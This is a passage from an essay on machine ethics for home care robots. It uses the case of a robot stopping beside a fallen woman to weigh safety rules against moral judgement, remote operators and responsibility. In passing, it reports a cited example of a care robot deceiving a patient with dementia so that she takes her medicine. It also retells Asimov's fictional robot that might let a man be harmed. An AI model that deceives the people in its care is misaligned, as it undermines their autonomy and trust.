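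By this test the tablet round is a borderline case. Carrying a box down a hallway takes no moral agency, but people would blame a paid carer who found the woman on the floor and just stood there holding the tablets. A neighbour who delivers someone's tablets usually also checks that they are all right, without being asked. Whether the robot has taken over a moral role depends on whether it replaces only the delivery or also the check.

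Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. A therapy dog in a home for older people is in a morally charged situation, and its trainers make sure that it is safe and reliable. Nobody demands that it reason about ethics, because nobody has given it a moral role. The same is true of a heart monitor in intensive care. Their most developed example is Corti, a program that analyses emergency calls and estimates from the caller's speech and breathing whether someone is having a heart attack. It is used in life-and-death situations, but it only informs the operator, who decides what to do.

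Several of the replies in Poulsen and colleagues discuss these examples. Adam Poulsen argues that a therapy dog that understood the residents' values would be better for them, and that a care robot unable to see that someone is lonely will neglect her. This shows that a moral dog would be better, but not that an ordinary one is inadequate. Susan and Michael Anderson accept the distinction between a moral situation and a moral role, and would keep people in charge where the ethics is in dispute. Fossa objects that Corti proves little because it was never meant to work without an operator.

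Alejandro Rosas compares Corti with a cash machine, which pays out money without human approval. He argues that the difference is one of reliability rather than ethics, because the cash machine is completely reliable about the facts it needs and Corti is not. If Corti could recognise a heart attack as well as a person can, it could send the ambulance itself, following a rule of the form "if the facts are these, do this". A robot that could reliably recognise a fall in the hallway could phone for help on the same basis and remain an implicit ethical agent.

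Corti therefore supports van Wynsberghe and Robbins's conclusion that a machine can be valuable in a moral setting without moral reasoning. It does not support the four-step argument, because Corti is useful only if it can tell callers apart and signal the operator accordingly. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins oppose machines that reason about right and wrong, but their case does not rule out machines that recognise the situation they are in.

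Corti also shows how to keep a person in the decision, which is easier in a hallway than on the road. Formosa and Ryan rely heavily on the example of self-driving cars, which may have to choose whom to hit before anyone could intervene. A robot that has stopped next to a fallen woman has minutes to reach somebody. It could send her daughter a picture and let the daughter judge the situation, provided the woman had agreed to this and the daughter answers.

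Fossa thinks few people would want a machine that froze whenever it met a situation calling for moral evaluation, since it would keep needing help. A robot that froze only at morally difficult moments would also have to recognise them, which is harder than recognising a cat. If it froze at everything instead, it would avoid that problem, but the daughter would learn very little from its requests for help.

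The distinction between situations and roles has one weakness in a home, because it assumes that somebody decides to give the machine a moral role, and families often never decide this. Brenda Marquis goes out for hours at a time because a robot is with her husband. The makers of a robot like that can truthfully describe it as a machine for reminders and fetching, even when nobody else is watching him. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could reply that the family should give the role to a named person, such as a neighbour who looks in at nine, which is good advice at least for families who have such a neighbour.

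### Restricting where robots work

Another argument for moral machines is that engineers cannot foresee everything a complicated robot will meet or do, so the robot needs some moral competence of its own. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would restrict the robot's surroundings instead. The designers of AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, could not predict its next move, but nobody worried about this because it could only play Go.

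Robbins later developed this idea as envelopment, which means fitting the surroundings to the machine. Formosa and Ryan explain it with Robbins's example of a dishwasher. A humanoid robot washing up at the sink might hit somebody with its arm, whereas a dishwasher does the same job inside a box. Robbins considers an AI system enveloped when people know its training data, inputs, functions, outputs and boundaries. For self-driving cars, he suggests special zones that exclude pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers and have signs the cars can read in any weather.

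Formosa and Ryan object to confining self-driving cars to zones for two reasons. If the cars are safer than human drivers, people outside the zones are left with the more dangerous drivers. Unexpected events also still happen inside the zones, such as an animal crossing the barrier or the car in front breaking down. Sison and Redín reply that artificial moral agents bring ethical problems of their own, which is true but doesn't show which set of problems is smaller. Winfield, writing in Poulsen and colleagues, doubts that complexity is a special reason for moral machines. He argues that every robot behaves somewhat unpredictably among people because people are unpredictable.

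Envelopment could help a lot with the tablet round. The most thorough version replaces the round with an automatic dispenser next to the woman's chair. A less drastic one gives the robot a marked strip of floor that everyone keeps clear, or a rail along the ceiling, with a gate to keep the cat out. These measures are cheap and dull, and a designer should probably try them before anything cleverer.

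They also have drawbacks, because the space being adapted for the robot is somebody's home. Some frail people steady themselves on the furniture as they walk, so clearing a hallway for the robot could make a fall more likely. A household can keep bags out of the strip, and cats with some effort, but envelopment can't exclude the most important obstacle, the woman who lives there.

Sharkey would restrict the robot's role as well as its surroundings. She reviewed attempts to program or train robots to behave ethically and found that they worked only in narrow domains, such as guarding a hole or deciding whether to remind a patient about a medicine. She also found that no artificial system came close to meeting the psychologist Bertram Malle's requirements for moral competence: a moral vocabulary, a system of norms, moral thinking and feeling, moral decision and action, and the ability to communicate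 about all of it. Her survey predates today's large language models, which have at least the vocabulary, so this part of her case needs new evidence.

She also doubted that robots would acquire moral competence soon, partly because human morality may grow out of the capacity to feel pain and to care for kin, which robots lack. In Poulsen and colleagues, the Andersons disagree, arguing that feelings often lead people to behave badly and that a robot needs to recognise human feelings without having any.

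Sharkey's account is more useful for the hallway. She argues that a decision needs moral competence when the situation is ambiguous, depends on reading the people involved, and has no single correct answer. She therefore doubts that a cash machine or an aeroplane's autopilot makes ethical decisions. By this standard, most of the hallway cases are matters of safety, because the robot should clearly wait for a sleeping cat and call for help when somebody has collapsed. The hard case is the woman who is sitting on the floor by choice and wants the robot to leave her alone.

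Sharkey asks how a robot could care well for older people without understanding their needs, and she wants people to keep robots out of roles that demand such understanding. She does not conclude that a robot that halts is good enough for a frail person. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins, by contrast, accept safe machines in morally serious places as long as nobody gives the machines a moral role. Sharkey thinks that caring for an older person is already such a role. She could accept a robot that carries tablets to a woman who also has human visitors, but hardly one that has replaced the visits.

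The Andersons and Poulsen reply that there aren't enough human carers. The Andersons argue that it is ethically better to develop machines for this work than to leave it undone, as long as the machines behave ethically. For a woman living alone, the alternative to an imperfect robot may be no carer at all. The shortage is a reason to use robots, but it doesn't by itself show that they need moral reasoning.

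Sison and Redín add that robots face moral choices only where people have put them. A law could require a human to make the decisions in certain settings, much as the law stops minors from buying guns. Formosa and Ryan can accept this and still ask what a robot should do once people have put it in a home.

### The word "moral" and the call for a moratorium

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object to the word "moral" as well as to the machines. Like Noel Sharkey, another critic of robots in sensitive roles, they call such words linguistic Trojan horses because they imply human qualities that the machine does not have. A buyer who hears of a "moral" robot may believe that it cares about her. That may sell more robots, but it draws her into a one-sided and deceptive relationship. They also argue that ethics covers rights, freedoms and competing ideas of a good life, so merely avoiding injury to people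 does not make a machine moral. In their view, machine ethicists should either explain what makes their machines more than safe or call them safe robots.

Sharkey would use plainer names, describing Winfield's robots as addressing safety concerns and the Andersons' medicine system as a patient reminder. She also reports a strict test from Miller and his colleagues, under which a machine makes ethical decisions only if it can sense the world, measure how acceptable the present situation is, and reprogram itself to do better next time. A robot that stands beside the woman all night, and would do the same after her next fall, fails the last condition, as does one that phones her daughter by a fixed rule. Few manufacturers would want their robots to meet that condition, because a safety function that rewrites itself is hard to certify.

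In Poulsen and colleagues, Fossa also dislikes calling machines "agents", but he thinks "safe" can't replace "moral". He imagines a very weak patient with sound judgement who decides to stop eating. Her robot keeps feeding her, gently and without injury. Something has gone morally wrong even though nothing unsafe has happened. The example shows that the two words mean different things, but it doesn't show that a robot should decide whether to stop feeding her.

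Erica Neely asks why "moral" should suggest feelings at all, since neither Kant's ethics nor utilitarianism requires feelings for moral action. But van Wynsberghe and Robbins are worried about customers, and an 82-year-old reading an advertisement is unlikely to be thinking of either theory. The Andersons are closer to the critics here, since they think it is wrong to fool vulnerable people into believing that a robot has feelings for them.

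Van Wynsberghe and Robbins end by asking for a moratorium on selling robots marketed as having ethical reasoning skills. The moratorium would give academics time to study the questions and protect buyers, bystanders and society in the meantime. They place the burden of proof on machine ethicists, who they think have given no good reason to build such machines.

Winfield's reply carries some weight because he agrees with much of the critique. He does not think explicit ethical agents are inevitable, and he doubts that it is wise to use them outside the laboratory. But he called the moratorium premature, because in 2019 only a few laboratory prototypes existed and nobody had begun commercial development. Supporters of the moratorium could answer that it is easier to forbid a product before companies have invested in it.

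The lack of a good reason to build something is still not enough to justify banning it. Many products are sold without anyone having shown that they are needed. If the danger is that buyers will misunderstand the word "moral", rules on advertising would deal with it less restrictively. Self-help books also mislead people about how to live, and few people would ban them. A moratorium, supposedly for buyers' protection, would stop even well-informed adults from buying a machine they wanted.

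The proposed moratorium might also achieve little, since it applies to robots that companies claim can reason ethically. A company could drop the claim and sell the same robot. The moratorium would not affect a hallway robot that halts, or one that recognises a fall and phones for help.

### Who is responsible for what the robot does

These writers also want responsibility to stay with people. Sharkey draws on the philosopher Deborah Johnson, who held that the people who made and laid a landmine are responsible when somebody steps on it and it explodes, even if they left years before. Johnson thought the same would be true of a more sophisticated mine that assessed its surroundings before exploding, because people would have written its decision rules. She and Miller later warned that calling computers moral agents is dangerous because it distances developers, owners and users from what their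 machines do.

The Andersons want much the same thing, although they build machines that reason about ethics. In Poulsen and colleagues' paper, they write that their machines lack the qualities that would make them morally responsible, and that a machine's designers and builders should be blamed for its unethical behaviour. If they are right, a robot can weigh ethical principles without taking any responsibility away from people. The critics' worry is then about how people will talk and behave around such robots. That worry is reasonable because people tend to blame robots when something goes wrong.

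Formosa and Ryan spread responsibility more widely. They accept that when a robot makes some decisions itself, nobody may be fully responsible for the result, but they think law or convention can fill this gap. They borrow the philosopher Sven Nyholm's comparison to dog owners, who may have to answer for what their dogs do even though they don't fully control them. Owners and makers could likewise share responsibility for a robot, and a compulsory tax or insurance scheme could cover the damage. Formosa and Ryan admit that this won't satisfy people who want to see a particular person punished.

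Sison and Redín find these arrangements inadequate. A compulsory scheme makes every user pay for one person's wrongdoing, and it may encourage carelessness. They draw instead on Aristotle, who held people responsible for their voluntary actions, meaning actions that start in the person and that the person understands. A machine gets its goals from outside and chooses only the means, so it never acts voluntarily, however complicated its program, and responsibility has to lie with the people behind it.

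Sison and Redín give the example of a passenger who ignores a self-driving car's instructions and climbs into the back seat on a busy highway. He doesn't want a crash, but if one happens, it is voluntary in its cause because he chose to do what led to it. Had he stayed in the driver's seat and taken care, the blame might fall on the designers. Sison and Redín think this closes the responsibility gap, which fits poorly with their complaint elsewhere that gaps remain. Their argument works when somebody has been careless, but less well when the designer, the owner and the user have all been careful and a system trained on data makes a mistake that none of them could have expected.

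Their account also settles less than it seems to. Even if they are right that no robot should be called a moral agent, a family still has to choose between a robot that waits and one that phones someone.

The same reasoning applies to the robot that only halts. A designer chose the rule "stop and wait", knowing that the obstacle would one day be the person who lives there. However simple the rule, the designer is responsible for the wait, and so is the company that sold the robot for use by people living alone. A relative who knew that the robot would call nobody, and arranged no other check, may share some responsibility.

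A fixed stopping rule makes responsibility easier to trace. After an accident, an investigator can read the rule, see what it required the robot to do, and find out who approved it. If a trained classifier mistakes a person for laundry, it is much harder to establish why, or whether the manufacturer should have foreseen the mistake. The simpler robot has this advantage even if halting can sometimes do harm.

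## The case that some robots need moral judgement

A designer who accepts responsibility for the robot's long wait in the hallway still has to decide what it should do instead. Some machine ethicists think she can't decide this from safety rules alone. Much of the harm in a home happens because nobody acts, and these ethicists argue that a robot able to prevent such harm will sometimes have to work out what is right.

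### Asimov's inaction clause

Isaac Asimov raised the issue in his science fiction of the 1940s. His robots' First Law forbids them to injure a human being "or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". A robot that stops a metre from a fallen woman and stands there all night obeys the ban on injury but breaks the inaction clause.

Asimov also saw how much trouble the inaction clause could cause. In his story *Little Lost Robot*, people at a research station work near radiation for periods too short to hurt them, but the robots keep rushing in to save them, so the station obtains some robots without the clause. Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist, objects that such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then not catch it. A household robot that followed the full law might call an ambulance whenever the woman sat on the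 floor, but one without the clause would have no reason to call at all.

Alan Winfield, in his contribution to Poulsen and colleagues, thinks the intention behind an act is what makes it ethical. He is answering van Wynsberghe and Robbins, who suspect that "moral" machines are just safe ones. In his thought experiment, you stop a child absorbed in her phone from walking into a large hole in the pavement. You have kept her safe, but most bystanders would also say that you did something good, because you foresaw what would happen and acted out of care for her.

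He accepts that robots have no intentions and says that a moral robot embodies the good intentions of its designers, but a fence around the hole would embody good intentions in the same way. The thought experiment shows that keeping someone safe can be a moral act by whoever arranges it, but not that the protective device has to reason about ethics. A robot that phones for help by a fixed rule could embody just as much care as one that deliberates.

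Ben Byford, another contributor, is more concerned with situations that designers did not foresee. A robot with only safety features may do nothing when it meets a situation its program doesn't cover, and Byford thinks moral reasoning might let it do something useful. Moral reasoning might, but a default rule to call somebody in such situations would too.

### A test for which machines need it

Formosa and Ryan offer a test for deciding which machines may need moral judgement. At least one of three conditions must hold:

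- The machine's inaction would allow harm, for instance because somebody needs rescuing.
- The machine must weigh the safety of two or more people.
- Safety conflicts with another important value, such as a patient's right to make her own decisions.

They add the condition that handing the decision to a person must be impossible, too slow, too inefficient, or otherwise unnecessary or inappropriate. Self-driving cars easily qualify because a crash leaves no time to ask anyone. A toaster does not qualify, since it is very unlikely ever to be in a position to rescue anyone.

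The word "unnecessary" weakens the proviso, because somebody might call it unnecessary to ask a person whenever a robot could make the decision competently. The proviso would then exclude very little. The proviso is more useful if it covers only decisions that no suitable person can make in time, or that it would be wrong to pass on to a person.

The inaction condition is also very broad. A smoke alarm meets it, because staying silent during a fire allows harm and there is no time to ask anybody whether it should sound. Yet a smoke alarm works well with a fixed threshold. Formosa and Ryan say only that such machines *may* need moral judgement, so the smoke alarm doesn't refute them. But it does show that the danger of doing nothing is a reason for a machine to act, not necessarily to deliberate. Deliberation is useful when it is unclear which action is right.

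Their proposal is fairly modest, since they accept that a machine can have moral judgement in one narrow area and none elsewhere. Their simplest example is a car programmed to maximise total happiness, which counts the pedestrians in each lane when a crash is unavoidable and steers towards the smaller number. They think engineers could probably build a crude version now, but leave open whether anyone should. A robot that could only weigh a person's refusal of a tablet against the effects of missing a dose would also qualify as having moral judgement. They expect care robots to need such abilities "eventually", but urge caution, partly because people could use robots to justify neglecting isolated older people.

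### The test in the hallway

The laundry bag and cat cases fail the test even if a late dose would be harmful, because the woman is in her chair and the robot can ask her what to do.

The fall meets the inaction condition, but it meets the proviso only if the robot can't reach anyone by telephone. If the robot gets through to a relative or an emergency operator, that person can decide what happens next, and the fall fails the test. The case also resembles the smoke alarm, because hardly anyone disputes that a frail woman who can't get up needs help.

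The answer is less clear when the robot can't reach anyone. In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz describes a home care robot that must consult a remote supervisor before giving a largely immobile patient any medicine. The patient is in terrible pain and asks for a painkiller, which would be harmless, but the connection is down. The robot can break the rule or let the patient suffer needlessly. Scheutz suggests that a human carer would consider how bad the pain was and whether she could later justify breaking the rule.

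Scheutz also explains why small additions to the program may not solve such problems. Suppose a designer gives the robot a list of forbidden actions. The robot will then do nothing in some situations, so she also forbids doing nothing where that is unacceptable. Eventually the robot meets a situation in which every option is forbidden. She could program it to choose the option with the highest score, but if the score counts energy use, the robot might save energy by phoning for help and waiting when it should have carried a badly injured man straight to hospital. Scheutz concludes that the robot needs to represent obligations and values and to reason about them.

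The same problem would arise in the hallway if the fallen woman asked for painkillers from the robot's tray while the connection was down. This variant passes the test. But Scheutz stipulates that the medicine is harmless, and a real robot could hardly establish that. The woman might have hit her head, and some painkillers make bleeding worse. Her doctor could do most of the moral judgement weeks earlier by leaving a standing instruction that allows a certain dose of a certain drug if nobody answers, much as doctors already prescribe medicines to take "as needed".

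Suppose the woman lives with her husband. If both have fallen, one call brings help for both. If she has fallen and he is waiting for his tablets, the robot can phone first and then deliver them if there is room to pass. A real conflict requires an unlucky combination of circumstances. For example, she is lying in the hallway, and he is in the living room with dangerously low blood sugar and needs the glucose the robot is carrying. The robot has just enough room to squeeze past her, but it might run over her hand. An emergency operator might decide what it should do within a minute or two. If nobody answered, the robot would have to weigh her safety against his, so this variant would pass the test.

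A designer might reasonably decide that the robot should never drive that close to a person on the floor. That rule would sometimes lead to the wrong action, but so would having the robot estimate both risks from a camera image.

A woman refusing her tablets is a more common case, and it supports Formosa and Ryan's argument better because her safety conflicts with her right to refuse. If she is thinking clearly, she should decide, and the robot can accept her answer. But it must still choose whether to remind her again in an hour, tell her doctor, tell her daughter, or say nothing.

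With most medicines, the robot has time to pass this decision to somebody else, but doing so may be inappropriate. If the robot asks the daughter whether she should know that her mother has refused a tablet, it reveals the refusal by asking. A faster connection would not solve this, so the refusal passes the test more clearly than the fall does. The woman who is sitting on the hallway floor by choice, sorting photographs, raises the same difficulty, because the robot would already be intruding on her if it called her daughter to ask whether to leave her alone.

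Poulsen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which an older person asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. Erica Neely thinks the answer depends on what the robot is for. If it serves as a second pair of hands, it should bring the wine, just as a grabbing stick picks up whatever its owner reaches for. If the person accepted the robot to look after their health, it should probably refuse, because they agreed in advance to some interference. But she adds that patients have a right to refuse treatment, and that the wine might do a dying patient more good than harm. She concludes that a care robot might well need moral judgement to take all this into account. Susan and Michael Anderson would let the doctor tell the robot beforehand when to get in touch, for instance if heavy drinking would conflict with a medicine.

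Agreements of this kind could cover most refusals. The woman could decide with her doctor that the robot should report two missed doses in a row and nothing else. This works less well if her state of mind changes. If an infection leaves her confused and she pushes the tablets away, it is hard, even for a nurse, to tell whether she is exercising her right to refuse or has temporarily lost the ability to do so. A robot that detected signs of confusion could report them and leave the assessment to the doctor, so it would only have to judge whether to report.

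Moral judgement could also make the robot less trustworthy, as Formosa and Ryan concede. They mention a care robot that deceives a patient with dementia so that she takes her medicine. A woman who knew her robot might lie for her own good would have a new reason to refuse tablets from it.

### Freezing, feeding and pushing

Fossa, also writing in Poulsen and colleagues, objects that machines that freeze when they face moral questions would no longer work autonomously. He sees three options for self-driving cars: society can forbid them, companies can build them without any sensitivity to moral questions, or engineers can try to make them choose within agreed moral limits. He prefers to explore the third, though he admits that putting the values into computer language may prove impossible.

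This is persuasive for cars, because a passenger who must take over at every hard moment is still a driver. It is less persuasive for a robot that can wait, because how much autonomy the robot loses by asking depends on how often it has to ask. A robot that makes its round every evening and needs somebody's decision once a month works alone on 29 evenings out of 30, and few owners would call it useless.

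Fossa describes a patient who decides to stop eating, but whose robot keeps feeding her safely. This is the opposite problem, because the robot does wrong by continuing. A rule to halt when in doubt would happen to give the right answer, but it would also leave another patient hungry because she turned her head away in confusion or disliked the soup. No default is neutral, because each favours either the patient's survival or her refusal. A designer could make the robot stop at any refusal and notify a nurse, which is usually enough because a meal can wait an hour. Fossa is right that a designer who thought only about physical safety would have no reason to include this feature.

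The Andersons argue that ethics is about taking the best action as well as preventing harm, and that the best action can involve causing harm. A robot looking after a young child might rightly push him over to stop him running in front of a speeding car, but a rule never to hurt anyone would forbid the push.

The equivalent actions in the hallway are milder. To get help for the fallen woman, the robot might have to sound a loud alarm at night, send a picture of her in her nightdress, or unlock the front door for a stranger. She may dislike all of these, but each is better than leaving her on the floor. The robot shouldn't try to lift her, because moving somebody with a broken hip can make the injury worse. The Andersons' principle therefore supports some intrusion on her privacy and comfort, but gives little support here for physical force. Force is also riskier when the robot is mistaken,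 because a robot that pushes a child over after mistaking a shadow for a car hurts him for no benefit.

### Is failing to help as bad as doing harm?

Most people think it is worse to push somebody into a river than to leave somebody who has fallen in. If they are right, it is easier to defend a robot that halts beside the fallen woman than one that runs her over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes James Rachels's classic argument against this view. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him to die. Rachels thought Smith behaved no worse than Jones, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

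Warren Quinn replied that two unjustified acts can be equally bad even if one kind of act is normally harder to justify. In his view, people's right not to be harmed is stronger than their right to be helped. In the glucose case, the robot could therefore drive over the wife's hand only if the benefit to her husband were much greater than her injury. But Quinn's view doesn't excuse leaving her on the floor when the robot could help just by making a phone call, because hardly anything would justify not helping.

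Defenders of halting also need the robot's wait to count as merely allowing harm, and it doesn't always. By one test, the robot merely allows a harm if the harm would have happened without it. The woman would probably have fallen anyway. But if her daughter used to visit every evening and stopped when the robot arrived, then without the robot somebody would have found her. The test also gets some cases wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an SS officer who tortures a man to death while a colleague stands ready to do it in his place. The officer kills the man, but by this test he merely allows the death, because the man would have died anyway.

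Philippa Foot looked instead at how the harm comes about. She counted starting a harmful sequence of events or keeping it going as doing harm, and removing a barrier to the sequence or failing to stop it as allowing harm. On this account, the halted robot only allows the harm that follows from the fall. But Foot also noticed that people can do things by failing to act, as when an actor spoils a performance by not turning up. The missed tablets may be a similar case. If the woman relies on the robot to bring them, its failure to do so arguably spoils her treatment.

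Standing still can also do harm directly. In an example from Jonathan Bennett, one person finds himself sitting on another's chest, and she will suffocate unless he moves. Similarly, a robot that halts with its wheel on someone's hand keeps hurting them until it moves. Stopping suddenly can hurt people as well. Scheutz imagines a factory robot that detects a worker about to dash past and stops so suddenly that he runs into it. At home, a woman walking behind her robot with a walking frame could run into it in the same way.

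It also matters whether the robot caused the fall. In an example from Jason Hanna, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, somebody has poisoned a teapot and still has time to warn the man who will drink from it. If she must choose between warning him and saving five other people from drowning, it seems she has to warn him. So people have a stronger reason to stop a harm that they started themselves. If the woman tripped over the robot, the people who put it there have this stronger reason to make sure it calls for help. Since the robot's sensors may not show why she fell, it is sensible to design it to call whether or not it caused the fall.

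People can also remove protection that the woman already had. Jeff McMahan holds that withdrawing protection allows harm, rather than doing it, if you provided the protection yourself and it either still needed your effort or had not yet started to work. Otherwise, withdrawing it does harm. By this standard, a daughter who stops her evening visits because of the robot only allows any harm that follows. An installer who unplugs the woman's own fall alarm to make room for the robot's charger does harm if the woman then falls and nobody comes.

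The labels "doing" and "allowing" can mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports experiments by Cushman and colleagues suggesting that people's moral opinion of a behaviour affects whether they classify it as doing or allowing. Someone who already thinks the robot should have called for help may therefore say that it harmed her.

### Whose duty is it to help?

Human bystanders have some freedom not to help. Fiona Woollard connects this with ownership, arguing that our bodies and belongings would not really be ours if we were never permitted to allow harm. Helping someone does not interrupt a robot's own life, because it has none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frances Kamm argues that reasons against doing harm that rest on the victim's moral status apply to machines as much as to people, but reasons that rest on the agent's personal point of view may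 not, because machines have no experiences. This suggests that a robot should be as careful as a person not to injure anyone, and should help more readily than a stranger would, as long as helping doesn't burden other people too much.

It doesn't follow that the robot has a duty to rescue. A duty normally belongs to someone who can understand it and answer for neglecting it. This one fits the people who design, sell and install the robot much better, and they could easily add a phone call to the fallback. Rescue laws likewise apply to people. Germany and France can punish people who fail to help in an emergency when they could have done so safely. English law imposes no such general duty, but it does impose one on people who have taken on someone's care or created the danger.

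Woollard has argued that the way the distinction between doing and allowing applies to designers and users of machines depends partly on norms and conventions that don't exist yet. Swimmers expect a lifeguard to rescue them because everybody knows what lifeguards are for, but there is no such common understanding about a robot that carries tablets. Winfield, in Poulsen and colleagues, thinks a care robot with ethical abilities should be able to answer the question "what would you do if I fell down?" A robot without those abilities could answer it too, if its designers had decided what it would do. If it answered that it would stop and wait, the woman and her daughter could arrange for somebody else to check on her.

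## The case for judgement within fixed safety limits

A robot that obeys a fixed rule about collisions still has other choices to make. Once it has stopped in the hallway, it can wait, speak or phone someone, and none of these actions will cause a collision. The middle position in the debate lets the robot use some judgement in making such choices, but not in deciding whether to stop.

### Safety first, ethics second

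In his contribution to Poulsen and colleagues, Adam Poulsen argues that designers should make a robot safe first, add ethical decision-making only where it is sensible, and never let an ethical decision override a safety feature. His example is an autonomous wheelchair with proximity sensors that force it to stop when something is near. An impatient user can take over the steering and speed, because the chair is built to give him more independence. If the user is about to hit something or someone, the chair locks him out of the controls and drives itself again.

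A sceptic could reply that the wheelchair decides nothing. A switch for manual control would give the user the same independence, and the designer would have made the moral choice when she fitted it. A better example of an ethical decision would be a chair having to judge whether its user was alert enough to steer that day.

Poulsen wants robots to have "limited moral freedom", meaning they would make ethical decisions only in situations their designers have picked out in advance. He thinks this is prudent because there are no absolute moral truths to program. He thinks some robots should have no such freedom and should simply be safe. A surgical robot, for example, might injure the patient if it changed its plan for ethical reasons. He thinks care robots are different because good care depends on who is receiving it. Even Alejandro Rosas, who thinks fixed rules are enough for today's care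 robots, thinks a robot meant to make patients feel cared for would plausibly need some moral reasoning to balance their treatment against their feelings.

Some evidence suggests that the people concerned would accept Poulsen's order. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) describes an earlier international focus-group study in which older adults, family carers and professional carers ranked autonomy above the other values except where safety was at risk. This leaves open how large a risk must be before safety takes priority over autonomy.

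### A medicine robot that ranks its patient's values

Poulsen and Burmeister (2019), in *Overcoming carer shortages with care robots*, apply this idea to a hypothetical robot that delivers medicine in a nursing home. They divide values into intrinsic and extrinsic. Intrinsic values, such as safety, wellbeing and emergency help, are the goals of care. The designer fixes these, along with physical limits such as the speed of a robotic arm. Extrinsic values concern how a patient likes to be treated during care, and the robot keeps a ranked list of them for each patient. It updates the list by asking the patient or her guardian, listening to what they tell it, consulting other carers and checking its own record.

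In one of their scenarios, a patient has overslept and the robot arrives at her door with her medicine. The robot doesn't know she is half dressed. If she values privacy most, it knocks. If she values independence most, it again knocks, though it could call a human carer. If she values company most and cares little about privacy or dignity, it lets itself in and reminds her.

Poulsen and Burmeister first showed the design to a nurse, a roboticist, a computer ethicist and a computer scientist. Three of the four agreed that it was sensitive to patients' values, but they objected to the robot's attempts at persuasion, which included bringing the medicine to the patient's mouth. The ethicist suggested that the robot stand in front of the television instead, but the nurse's ban on intimidation would probably rule that out too. Poulsen and Burmeister dropped direct persuasion from the next stage.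 The computer scientist worried that the robot could become "insufferable" if it kept checking whether it had understood the patient's values.

The next stage was an online survey in August and September 2017, in which people imagined being the older person in two scenarios. Only 50 of the 102 respondents finished it, and the percentages are based on those 50. Two-thirds said they were likely or very likely to use the robot. In the bedroom scenario, 48 of the 50 trusted its decision to knock for the sake of privacy, and 37 trusted its decision to walk in on a patient who liked company. Only 20% would trust the robot without understanding how it made decisions, and 82% wanted to be able to change how it made them.

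These answers suggest that people like a robot to adapt to their preferences when they know what it will do and why. They don't show that a robot could discover those preferences, because the scenario supplied them. Only 12 of the people who finished were aged 50 to 79, and Poulsen and Burmeister call for a study of older people.

The design also fits badly with what the respondents asked for. It relies on a software model of consciousness, and Poulsen and Burmeister concede that patients probably couldn't examine or change how such a robot makes ethical decisions. A ranked list that the patient could read and reorder on a screen would suit the 82% better, and it wouldn't require a model of consciousness.

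### Between driving on and standing still

In the hallway, the safety layer ensures only that the robot doesn't run into whatever is in front of it. The designer can still choose from several fallbacks, and the robot can try them in order, starting with the least intrusive.

The robot can slow down before it has to stop. At a lower speed, it can safely get closer to a still obstacle, and its camera has more time to view it. Slowing down makes no difference if the obstacle is the laundry bag, but it may give the cat time to wake up and leave, and it spares the woman on the floor the sight of a machine rushing at her.

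The robot cannot go round an obstacle in this hallway, but in a wider one that would be the obvious way to deal with a bag. It would need to leave more room for a cat, which might move. Going round the woman could be worse than halting, because the robot would deliver her tablets to an empty chair and record a successful delivery, and a relative who checked the record would conclude that all was well.

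Next, the robot can announce that something is blocking its way, and the response may help it identify the obstacle. The bag will not react, and the cat may. If the woman calls back from the living room, and the robot's microphones can tell where the voice came from, the robot knows that she isn't the object on the floor. If she answers from the floor, the robot has learned something its camera may have missed.

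The robot can also ask her a question and let her decide. She can tell it from her chair to wait for the cat, or she can get up and move the bag herself. If she is sitting on the floor sorting photographs, she can say that she doesn't need help, and the robot can leave her alone. Silence is harder to interpret, because she may be unconscious, asleep in her chair or not wearing her hearing aid. The robot can repeat the question more loudly, but if she still doesn't answer, it has to treat her silence as a reason to call somebody.

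The robot might then try the daughter, a neighbour and finally an emergency line, giving each a minute or two to answer. It would contact the daughter far less often than a robot that messaged her after every ten-minute blockage. A bag or a cat in the way would lead to a call only if the woman also failed to answer, and then somebody should probably check on her anyway.

The sequence could take five minutes, and the robot does not need to move after it stops. Most of the sequence is a fixed procedure that an implicit ethical agent could follow. The robot needs judgement when it is unclear how the procedure applies, for instance when the woman says she is fine but slurs her words.

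### Handing the robot to a remote operator

Some companies already sell robots that come with human help. Chip.pl's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026) reported in July that NEO was due in American homes at the end of the year, and that 1X's operators would take over its more complicated tasks through a feature called Expert Mode. According to BGR, the Chinese company Unitree has told customers that most tasks will require remote operation. In both cases the operators are there to do chores and produce training data, not to respond to emergencies.

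The operator sees the home through two wide-angle cameras at roughly an adult's eye level and can also hear what is happening. According to SMARTmania, 1X promises that software will blur people in the picture, lights on the robot's head will change colour while an operator is connected, and the owner can declare rooms such as the bathroom off limits. SMARTmania points out that the blurring doesn't hide letters on the table. Chip.pl also raises the risk of intruders, who would gain control of a machine with capable hands as well as a camera.

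These protections would also have drawbacks after a fall. An operator looking at a blurred figure might not see that she was bleeding, and a robot barred from the bathroom couldn't find her there. 1X could lift the restrictions in an emergency, but a person or program would have to decide what counts as one.

Operators are also slow, but the wait for a scheduled session is the more serious delay. SMARTmania describes an early press trial in which NEO, controlled by a person throughout, took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing. An operator working at that speed would still be quick enough to look at a woman on the floor and phone for an ambulance.

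NEO's owner can also control it from anywhere with a phone app and a headset. If the woman shared that access with her daughter, the daughter could look down the hallway within a minute or two of an alert. The woman might prefer having her daughter look rather than a stranger, although her daughter could also look on evenings when nothing was wrong.

A robot may be able to detect a fall without showing anyone camera images. Zhong and Schmiedel describe a study in which Kim and colleagues asked carers and medical staff whether a robot should film an older person in the bathroom to detect falls. The medical staff were concerned about dignity and wanted the robot to stop filming if asked, whereas the carers saw observation as part of their duty. The findings led to software that analyses how a person's joints move and doesn't store the images.

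### May the robot bend a rule?

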